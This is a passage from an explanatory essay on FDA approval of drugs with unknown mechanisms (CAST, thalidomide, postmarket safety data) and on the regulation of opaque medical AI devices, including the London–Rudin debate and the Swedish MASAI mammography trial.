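| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
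| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them, but it was a mistake to conclude that suppressing them would prevent death. The extra beats may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of the danger. The drugs also slow the electrical signals in the heart, which can set off lethal rhythms in damaged muscle.

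If the trial's endpoint had been extra heartbeats, the drugs would have looked successful, because the investigators had selected patients in whom the drugs suppressed those beats. The CAST investigators found the harm by counting deaths, without having to explain them. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that study too in 1991. In its first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

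CAST is an extreme case, and some surrogates have served patients well. HIV medicines gained approval based on blood measurements and went on to save many lives. The record in cancer is more mixed. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better with 20 of them, or 43%. Some of the other trials were unfinished and others had measured another surrogate, so the remaining uses had not all failed.

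### Two drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy

A surrogate can fail to predict whether patients benefit, even when scientists know the exact cause of a disease. In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fault in a single gene prevents the body from making dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Boys with the disease gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young. Golodirsen and casimersen, two drugs from Sarepta Therapeutics, make cells skip a section of the gene's instructions so that they can produce a shortened dystrophin. There is good reason to expect this to help, because people born with a shortened but working dystrophin usually have a milder disease.

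The FDA gave golodirsen accelerated approval in 2019 and casimersen in 2021, based on the amount of dystrophin in muscle biopsies. Both drugs raised dystrophin, as the theory predicted, but only slightly. The average rose from 0.10% to 1.02% of the normal level with golodirsen, and from 0.93% to 1.74% with casimersen. Critics of such approvals doubted that increases this small would help patients.

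Sarepta's confirmatory trial compared the two drugs with placebo in 225 boys over 96 weeks, measuring how fast the boys climbed four steps. In November 2025 the company announced a difference of about 0.05 steps per second in favour of the drugs, which was not statistically significant. Sarepta argued that the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the trial and that other results were encouraging. The trial did not confirm the benefit that the approvals had assumed, though it does not prove that the drugs are useless.

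In this case the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change but could not show whether the change was large enough to matter. The same problem could arise with gene editing if a treatment corrects the right mutation in too few cells. The most important part of the plausible mechanism framework may therefore be its requirement that patients do better, which is separate from mechanism. That requirement is somewhat flexible, however, because the FDA also lets companies using the framework seek accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint.

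## How a drug's safety is judged without a known mechanism

In its June 2026 draft, the FDA calls substantial evidence of effectiveness "necessary but not sufficient" for approval, because the agency must also find the drug safe. All drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks when doctors use the drug as the label directs.

To prove effectiveness, a company chooses one claim in advance and tests it. Safety cannot be reduced to one claim, because a drug might damage the liver, the heart or an unborn child, in the first hour or the tenth year, and investigators cannot name every possible harm beforehand. Reviewers start from the harms that appeared in a limited number of patients, allow for others that did not appear, and decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. A 1 in 500 risk of death might be acceptable in a drug for advanced cancer but not in one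 for hay fever. The FDA says that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

A trial can also be big enough to prove that a drug works but too small or too short to show that it is safe. The FDA's draft gives this as one reason for running a second trial, even though a single trial is now the default for showing effectiveness.

### From animals to the first volunteers

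The company first tests the drug on animals to find out which organs it damages and at what dose. Most candidate drugs are never tested in people, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An ethics committee must also approve the plan before human tests begin. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee checks that volunteers will know the drug is experimental and that the investigators have kept the risks low.

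A bad result in animals does not necessarily prevent a drug's approval. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) examined the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Fourteen caused birth defects in animals, six caused cancer in animals, and five caused mutations in laboratory tests. The FDA approved them because it judged that their benefits to patients outweighed these and other risks.

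Results in animals also don't always hold in people. The FDA once restricted the distribution of endothelin receptor antagonists, which treat high blood pressure in the lungs and some kidney diseases, because they had caused birth defects in animals. Pharma Now's *FDA removes ERA embryofetal toxicity REMS requirements* reports that years of monitoring exposed pregnancies found no matching pattern of defects in people. The FDA dropped the pregnancy-related restrictions, but the labels still carry an instruction not to give these drugs to pregnant women.

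In Phase I, investigators give a few people a small dose and raise it in steps, checking for side effects before each one. If the animal studies missed a severe and immediate danger, the drug would probably injure a few closely watched volunteers rather than thousands of patients.

### How many patients take a drug before approval

The usual numbers come from an international guideline, ICH E1, which the FDA published as *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat conditions that are not life-threatening.

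| Length of treatment | Patients | What the numbers should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Any, including short-term | About 1,500 in total | A good estimate of harms that affect about 1% of patients within three months |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | Detection of delayed harms that affect roughly 0.5% to 5% |
| One year | At least 100 | Reasonable assurance, if no serious harm occurs, that the yearly rate is at most 3% |

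Under the guideline, companies are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline's numbers are a compromise between statistics and practicality, and also reflect experience that most side effects seem to appear within the first few months.

A company may need to test a drug on more patients if animal studies, similar drugs or the drug's pharmacology suggest a harm that appears late or worsens over time. It may also need more patients if the benefit is small, if only a few of the people treated will benefit, or if the evidence of benefit comes from a surrogate endpoint. Fewer patients may be enough when the disease is rare.

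The guideline does not list an unknown mechanism as a reason for a larger study, and some of the reasons it does list depend on knowing something about how the drug acts. A company whose drug resembles no other may therefore have no specific warning sign to follow up, even though not knowing how the drug works is a reason for caution.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that 1,500 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure. The true rate could still be above zero, because the patients may have been lucky. If the drug causes liver failure in a proportion p of patients, the probability that all n patients in a study escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

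(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

With 1,500 patients the bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. With 100 patients it is 3%, the figure in ICH E1. The calculation does not involve the drug's mechanism.

| True rate of the harm | Chance of no case among 1,500 patients | Expected cases among a million patients |
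|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 10,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 5% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 86% | 100 |

A company would have to treat about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. Many drugs reach the market after far smaller studies. Moore and Furberg found that for drugs approved in 2008 after an expedited review, a median of only 104 patients had received the drug in effectiveness trials, compared with 580 for the other drugs approved that year.

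The 3/n rule may also give too low a bound if investigators miss the harm, if later patients differ from those in the study, or if the study is too short. If only 100 of the 1,500 patients took the drug for a full year, the bound for a harm that begins after ten months is about 3% rather than 0.2%.

Seeing a case does not prove that the drug caused it, either. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack within a year anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.2%. Among 1,500 patients treated for a year, investigators would expect 18 heart attacks instead of 15, a difference well within the range of chance. They would need about 57,000 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But if a million people took the drug, it would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

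### Safeguards after approval

Because trials miss so much, the FDA keeps watching a drug after approval. It can order a company to change the label, for example by adding a boxed warning. If a warning is not enough, the agency can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), a safety programme that may restrict who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug.

The FDA can lift these restrictions once doctors have learned to manage a danger. AABB's *FDA Eliminates REMS for Approved CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) describes such a case. CAR T-cell therapies are cancer treatments made from a patient's own immune cells, and they can cause a dangerous immune reaction and damage the nervous system. The FDA ended the programmes because specialists had enough experience and established guidelines for treating both.

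Companies must report adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may also report them. A report shows that someone took a drug and became ill, but not that the drug was the cause. Reports work best for conditions that are otherwise very rare, because a few cases stand out, and badly for common ones such as heart attacks, because doctors would have no reason to find the extra cases unusual. The FDA therefore also searches large databases for patterns.

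Side effects can take years to detect. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examined a selection of especially serious reactions, and the articles describing them appeared a median of 7.5 years after the FDA approved the drug. This is not a typical delay for side effects, because the researchers chose extreme cases.

As a last resort, the FDA can withdraw approval, or the company can take the drug off the market itself.

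### Why regulators can accept undetected harms

Approving a drug that might injure 1 patient in 500 is tolerable only because the FDA usually has time to find the harm and limit it. A drug harms people who take it, and one patient's liver failure does not cause another's, so the total damage grows with the number of patients treated. The injured patients are also under medical care, so doctors tend to notice and record their cases. Once the FDA knows about the harm, it can prevent most new cases by restricting the drug or ending its sale.

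These conditions do not always hold. Thalidomide injured patients' children, and stopping the drug could not undo their injuries. Doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, from the 1940s, but did not discover until 1971 that it had caused a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters. Even in these cases, stopping the drug prevented further exposures. The argument is much weaker for a hazard that can spread by itself or that nobody can withdraw, which is a concern about some advanced AI systems.

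### How often problems appear later

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and the FDA's public safety communications. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the products, or 32%, had at least one such event. There were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, but only three withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

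So the FDA found an important new risk in about a third of the drugs but nearly always decided the drug was still worth having. The count includes only harms that somebody noticed and the agency acted on, so the share of drugs approved with undiscovered risks was probably higher.

Downing and colleagues did not compare drugs by whether their mechanism was known, so their results don't show whether unknown mechanisms lead to more events. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs, with a rate ratio of 3.8, and labels rarely give a known mechanism for these drugs. But events were also nearly twice as frequent among biologics, whose mechanisms are known more often than those of other drugs. The FDA has also put the same boxed warning on whole classes of psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, which may have raised the count for those drugs.

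A newer study of more drugs found a lower rate. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, followed 560 products approved from 2001 to 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken a safety action on 130 of them, or 23.2%. They examined whether a 2007 law expanding the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards, but this difference could have been due to chance. Among the drugs with an action in those five years, the median time to the first action was 3.1 years for those approved before the law took effect and 1.8 years for those approved afterwards.

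The figures are higher for cancer drugs with accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found later safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs, or 69.2%. The difference is partly due to ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which this study counted and Downing and colleagues did not. Most of the actions were such additions, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

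Mooghali and colleagues also found that harms turn up more often when someone looks for them. The FDA had asked for safety analyses in the confirmatory studies of 13 of the drugs. Twelve of these later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for such analyses where it already suspected a problem, which would also help explain the difference.

### Whether companies finish the follow-up studies

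The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further. Moore and Furberg counted 85 such commitments for the 20 drugs approved in 2008. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31%, and had submitted results for another eight.

According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, companies had 1,636 required studies open on 30 September 2024. Of these, 1,147 (70%) were on schedule, but that category includes studies whose start date has not arrived, and 616 of the 1,147 had not begun. The required studies include safety studies, trials in children and confirmatory trials. About 25% of the open safety studies were behind schedule or had ended early, compared with 41% of the studies in children.

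Results for a single year's studies are more informative. The FDA imposed 316 requirements in fiscal 2018. Six to seven years later, this was their status:

| Status in September 2024 | Share of the 316 studies |
|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35% |
| Released | 20% |
| Delayed | 24% |
| Not yet due to start, under way on schedule, or awaiting FDA review | 21% |

"Released" means that the FDA no longer requires the study, because the study has become impractical or uninformative or because the drug's approval has ended. The agency sometimes issues a revised requirement in its place.

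Most follow-up studies eventually close. In September 2007, the FDA's drug centre had 1,553 outstanding. According to the FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, companies had fulfilled 1,119 of these by the end of 2024, the agency had released 406, and 28 were still open. But 17 years is a long time to wait for an answer about safety, and patients can go on taking the drug in the meantime. About a quarter of the studies never produced an answer in the form the FDA had requested. A regulator that approves a product on limited evidence therefore needs a way to enforce the later studies, since the FDA's record suggests that companies' promises are not enough.

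### Thalidomide's return

In the 1990s the FDA had to decide whether to approve thalidomide, even though no one could explain its well-known worst danger. Doctors had reported that the drug quickly relieved erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. *Thalidomide*, a record of a scientific meeting held before the decision, shows that Frances Kelsey, still at the agency, spoke there about the application she had held up in 1960.

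The FDA announced its approval of thalidomide for ENL on 16 July 1998, with what *FDA Approves the New Thalidomide* (DePalma, 1998) called "unprecedented restrictions" on distribution. Nobody yet knew which molecule thalidomide acted on, either when it relieved ENL or when it damaged an embryo. But doctors knew the damage happened during pregnancy, which was enough to design a way to prevent it.

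The manufacturer, Celgene, set up the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (S.T.E.P.S.), in which every prescriber, pharmacist and patient had to enrol. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting treatment. A later Celgene document specifies further tests weekly for the first four weeks, then every four weeks, or every two weeks for women with irregular periods. The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* describes a patient survey that checked how well the system was working. Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) suggested that S.T.E.P.S. could become a model for other drugs with large benefits and grave risks.

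*Thalidomide use in the US* (2006) reports the results through 2004. About 124,000 patients had registered, and in later years most registered for cancer rather than ENL. About 6,000 were women who could become pregnant. Of these, 72 tested positive for pregnancy, but 69 of the results were false. One woman became pregnant while taking the drug and had a miscarriage. The other two were already pregnant when they received it.

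This is a very good record for a drug that had caused thousands of birth defects, but it does not come from a controlled comparison. Only 5% of the patients could become pregnant, many of those were seriously ill, and the programme could count only the pregnancies it heard about. Later insurance records contain evidence of both required pregnancy tests before treatment for only a small minority of such women, although some tests may not have generated a claim. The required tests can also interrupt cancer treatment when they give a false positive.

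The explanation began to emerge in 2010, when Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. With thalidomide attached, cereblon marks proteins that it would normally leave alone. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, it marks two proteins that the cancer cells need. In 2018 researchers reported that it also marks SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have defects similar to those caused by thalidomide, which supports this account, although other proteins may also be involved.

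The discovery explained why thalidomide had caused so little damage in mice. Their cereblon differs slightly from the human version, and thalidomide does not make it mark SALL4. Before any pregnant woman takes a new drug that acts through cereblon, chemists can now test whether it destroys SALL4. The current thalidomide label, reproduced in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Thalomid*, bases its pregnancy warning on the drug's mechanism of action as well as on human and animal data.

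But thalidomide and its chemical relatives lenalidomide and pomalidomide are all still restricted, because knowing how thalidomide harms an embryo does not make it any safer to take during pregnancy. The FDA had restricted lenalidomide before anyone identified cereblon, because its close resemblance to thalidomide was reason enough. In 2026 the FDA approved changes to the programme for pomalidomide to bring it into line with those for the other two drugs.

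## How the FDA treats medical AI whose workings are opaque

The FDA already decides whether companies may sell AI systems that nobody can fully explain. Most of these systems read medical images, and many use deep neural networks. Developers train such a network rather than writing its rules themselves. They show it thousands of scans labelled by doctors, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its answers match the labels. The developers can measure how often the network is right on new scans, but they usually cannot explain why it flagged one scan and passed another.

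This software is legally a medical device, and the FDA can accept weaker evidence for devices than for drugs. Drug approval requires adequate and well-controlled investigations. For a device, the FDA may also accept partly controlled studies, well-documented case histories and experience with products already on sale.

### Routes to market

The FDA lists three routes by which AI-enabled devices reach the market.

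| Route | Devices it covers | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo request | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | The same assurance, normally with more extensive clinical data |

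None of these routes requires the company to explain why its model gives the answers it does. For a 510(k), the new device must have the same intended use as the older one and be as safe and effective. The technology can differ, and the older device might not use AI at all.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and about 76% were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The previous year's total was 1,451. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices used generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. In July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 listed devices (96%) had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

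The 510(k) route does not usually involve a clinical trial. A company with an image-reading program typically tests it on stored scans with known diagnoses. Lin and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI-enabled devices. Nearly half of the summaries did not describe the study design, and only six reported data from a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen details that the summaries omit, but doctors and outside researchers cannot check them.

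Some companies have gone further and tested their systems prospectively. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. The company set accuracy targets in advance and enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the setting where doctors would use the system. The system correctly identified 87% of those who had the disease and 91% of those who did not. The trial measured accuracy but did not compare how many people lost their sight with and without the system.

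### Updating a model after clearance

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model on new data and change its behaviour. Companies might leave known errors in place if every update needed a new application, but if none did, the model in use could gradually come to differ from the one that was tested.

Congress dealt with this in December 2022 by allowing predetermined change control plans. A company can submit a plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the risks and benefits it foresees. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model on scans from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it matches the old one on a separate set of test scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.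 Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs one.

This resembles the FDA's proposal to let the maker of a gene editor add new versions to an existing licence. But a gene-editing company would have to rely partly on a well-supported mechanism, whereas a software company can just test the new version. Testing a model on stored scans is cheap and harms nobody, so the company can repeat it with each update. This is an advantage over drugs, but only if the stored scans resemble those of future patients.

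### Software that escapes device regulation

Some medical software does not need the FDA's permission at all. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress enacted on 13 December 2016, removed certain decision-support software from the definition of a device. Such software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
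3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Makary presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, found no fundamental deregulatory shift. The clearest relaxation is for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

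One example in the FDA guidance shows how opacity can bring software under regulation. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites reads a patient's records, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The doctor has plenty of time to consider them but cannot tell which information the program used, whether the training cases resembled the doctor's own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The program therefore fails the fourth criterion and counts as a device.

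A company can sell an opaque program, but it has to meet the FDA's device requirements first. Either the FDA checks the software before it goes on sale, or doctors check each recommendation, which they can do only if they can see what it is based on.

Drugs have no comparable exemption, for a practical reason. Even if doctors knew exactly how lithium worked, they could rarely use that knowledge to tell whether it would help the next patient. Transparency matters more for a program's recommendation because a doctor can catch an error before it affects the patient. If the program recommends a drug without accounting for the patient's kidney disease, a doctor who can see the inputs can notice the mistake and choose something else.

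The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language the software's purpose, inputs, general method, training data and validation results, and by having the software point out anything missing or unusual in the patient's data. This requires much less than an account of the model's internal computations, and is closer to a drug label than to an explanation of a drug's mechanism of action. At the FDA's public briefing *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency staff confirmed that software using a large language model could qualify if it gave doctors enough information to review the basis of its recommendations.

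Transparent software can still fall outside the exemption. Software that analyses scans or advises patients directly remains a device, however clearly its workings are explained. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to review its output. The agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which it says gets worse under time pressure. The guidance cites only one conference paper from 2004 for this, but there is newer evidence that some doctors defer too readily to AI even when they are not in a hurry.

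### London's argument from drugs

The philosopher Alex John London gave an influential defence of opaque medical AI in 2019, with lithium among his examples. He began by conceding the main complaints about deep learning systems, which are that they find statistical associations instead of causes, do not use a theory of disease, and reason in ways people cannot follow.

London then argued that much of medicine is in the same position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Experienced doctors also judge complicated cases partly by associations they may be unable to explain. Medicine's explanations have also often been wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies, believing that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London concluded that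 where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will harm patients.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a consistency argument, which holds that medical AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so if opacity is acceptable in a drug, it is acceptable in a model. *Believing in black boxes* (McCoy, Brenna and Chen, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion, pointing out that many well-tested treatments and doctors' judgements also lack full explanations. It argues that explainability is valuable only as a means to things like better performance and trust, so developers should not pursue it regardless of the drawbacks.

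London accepted that treating AI like drugs also means testing and restricting it like drugs. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which it had been validated, as a drug's label limits its approved uses. Companies would test a system on varied data, compare it with standard care in prospective trials using outcomes that matter to patients, and keep auditing it in use. Most devices on the FDA's list reached the market with far less evidence. The comparison with drugs therefore supports tolerating opacity, but not the way most opaque devices have been cleared.

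Trials may also not work as well for AI as they do for drugs. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) agree that the two fields share the features London listed, but observe that those features are not why trials work in medicine. Experience has shown that trials can manage the risks those features create in medicine, and trials would have to be tried in AI to learn whether the same is true there. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore treat the analogy as a source of research strategies, not as proof that the strategies will succeed.

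They also describe ways a model can fail after passing its tests. An image classifier may learn a shortcut, such as a mark that one hospital adds to its scans, and then fail on scans without the mark. A model that identifies COVID-19 from symptoms may get worse as the virus mutates and the typical symptoms change. Nobody can predict this failure without knowing which symptoms the model relies on. Drugs can lose their effect too, as antibiotics do when bacteria become resistant, but a new hospital scanner can change the images a classifier receives, while it doesn't change the biology of mood disorders.

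### The pneumonia patients with asthma

London discussed a well-known case that both sides can use. Rich Caruana and colleagues were predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions, but models trained on the same records predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home could have killed some of them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

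London replied that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needed that care. He proposed stating exactly which decision a system was for and testing it on that decision.

That is sound advice, but it understates the value of reading the model. A test on further records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because doctors had treated those patients in the same way. A randomised trial in which the model influenced admissions could have exposed the danger, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died. The researchers found the problem without putting anyone at risk because they could read the pattern in a simpler model. So even if a trial is the better way to judge whether a system works, some insight into the model can prevent a harmful trial.

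### Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the assumption that accurate models usually have to be opaque. She favours interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules. She argues that these usually perform about as well as complex models when the data consist of meaningful categories like age and test results. Her main example, from criminal justice, is COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors to predict whether people will be arrested again. A three-rule model based only on age and past crimes was equally accurate.

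A complicated model also creates more opportunities for mistakes after testing. If clerks enter 130 items on each form and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

If Rudin is right, opaque models differ from drugs in an important way. Psychiatrists can't simply replace lithium with an equally good drug whose mechanism is known, but a developer may be able to replace an opaque model with an interpretable one that is just as accurate. In that case, the opaque model has no benefit that could offset its opacity.

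The best reply to Rudin is that her argument is weakest for medical images, and about three-quarters of the devices on the FDA's list are in radiology. An X-ray consists of millions of pixels, none of which means anything by itself, and deep learning has brought large gains on images. Rudin acknowledges those gains, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Her argument is much stronger for software that works from ordinary patient records.

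Many developers have tried to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards. Typically, they train a second, simpler model to imitate the first one's answers, or use a heat map to mark the parts of an image that influenced the result. Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be completely faithful, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Heat maps also don't show how the model used the parts they mark. In an example Rudin gives from an image classifier, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one for "transverse flute".

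Babic, Gerke and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, agree with Rudin about these explanations but draw a different conclusion. They say the explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", because doctors may think they understand a model when they have seen only a plausible story about it. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a quite different explanation. Babic and colleagues want regulators to stop asking for explanations and require well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Doctors could then trust a model as they trust an FDA-approved drug, which many prescribe without knowing the details of its trials.

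Ghassemi and colleagues took the same position in a 2021 *Lancet Digital Health* article. They compared AI to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors know from many randomised trials to be safe and effective "despite competing explanations" of how it works (quoted in Error Statistics, *The AI/ML Wars*, 2022).

These criticisms apply to explanations given to a doctor about one patient, but explanations are more useful to developers. Heat maps from thousands of scans might repeatedly highlight a hospital's mark in the corner, and developers could then check whether the network had learned a shortcut. Babic and colleagues accept that explanations can help researchers find ideas to test, but think regulators should not make explanations a condition of sale.

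They do want interpretable models in some cases. If a hospital used AI to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, patients would be entitled to know the rules in advance, even if an interpretable model was somewhat less accurate. The reason is fairness, which no accuracy trial can establish. Drug approval has no real parallel, because a drug does not decide who gets treated.

### What a trial of medical AI measures

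Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, support randomized trials of medical AI but argue that they are harder to interpret than drug trials. A drug acts on the patient's body, whereas a diagnostic program usually acts through a doctor, who may follow its advice, ignore it or misunderstand it. The trial therefore tests the software and the doctor together, so the result may not hold for other doctors.

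They illustrate this with a study by Tschandl and colleagues of dermatologists who used AI to diagnose skin cancer. Less experienced doctors benefited considerably, though they tended to accept the AI's answer even when they had been confident of a different one. Experienced doctors gained only a little, and when they had been confident and changed their minds, they were usually wrong to do so. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore overstate how useful the AI is to senior ones. At the time, only seven randomised trials of this kind existed, and those that reported the number of doctors had between four and eight, which is too few even with thousands of patients.

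Blinding is also difficult, because doctors can tell whether they are getting help. One trial of AI that finds polyps (small growths in the bowel) gave the control group a sham system that highlighted bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI assistance with deliberate distraction, which would make the assistance look better than it was. Doctors may also try harder when they feel they are competing with a machine, or become careless once they are used to it. Junior doctors who always have the software may never learn to notice its mistakes.

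Equipment also matters. Google Health introduced a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, many of which staff had taken in poor light, and patients whose photographs were rejected had to come back another day.

Better trial design can solve part of the problem. Researchers can randomise each patient separately, so that every doctor works both with and without the AI, and they can continue the trial until the AI is no longer new to the doctors. Genin and Grote also want researchers to find out how the AI changed doctors' decisions. This is a kind of mechanism, but an observer in the clinic could discover it without examining the model's inner workings.

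None of this justifies relying on stored data instead. An early study suggested that an AI system diagnosed childhood cataracts better than doctors, but in a later randomised trial it was less accurate than senior consultants.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden answers some of these objections. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this procedure or to screening supported by an AI program, Transpara. The program scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

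| Result | With AI (53,043 women) | Standard reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Genin and Grote make the same point about tiny polyps. The researchers therefore chose interval cancers as their main outcome. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next appointment, and the screening missed many of them. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

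The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. But the researchers aimed to show that AI was not worse by more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. AI-supported screening met this target with 44% fewer readings. The share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result was 98.5% in both groups.

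The trial established this without anyone having to explain how Transpara scored an image. It is good evidence for London's position and much stronger than the evidence behind a typical 510(k) clearance. Its limits are like those of a drug trial. It tested one program in one country with mostly experienced radiologists, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. A hospital with different equipment or a newer version of the software would need some reason to expect the same result.

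### Prescribing without a doctor's visit

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds the arguments against opaque AI compelling when the system acts autonomously, but not for all unexplained medical AI. A pilot in Utah is testing how far a state can reduce a doctor's role.

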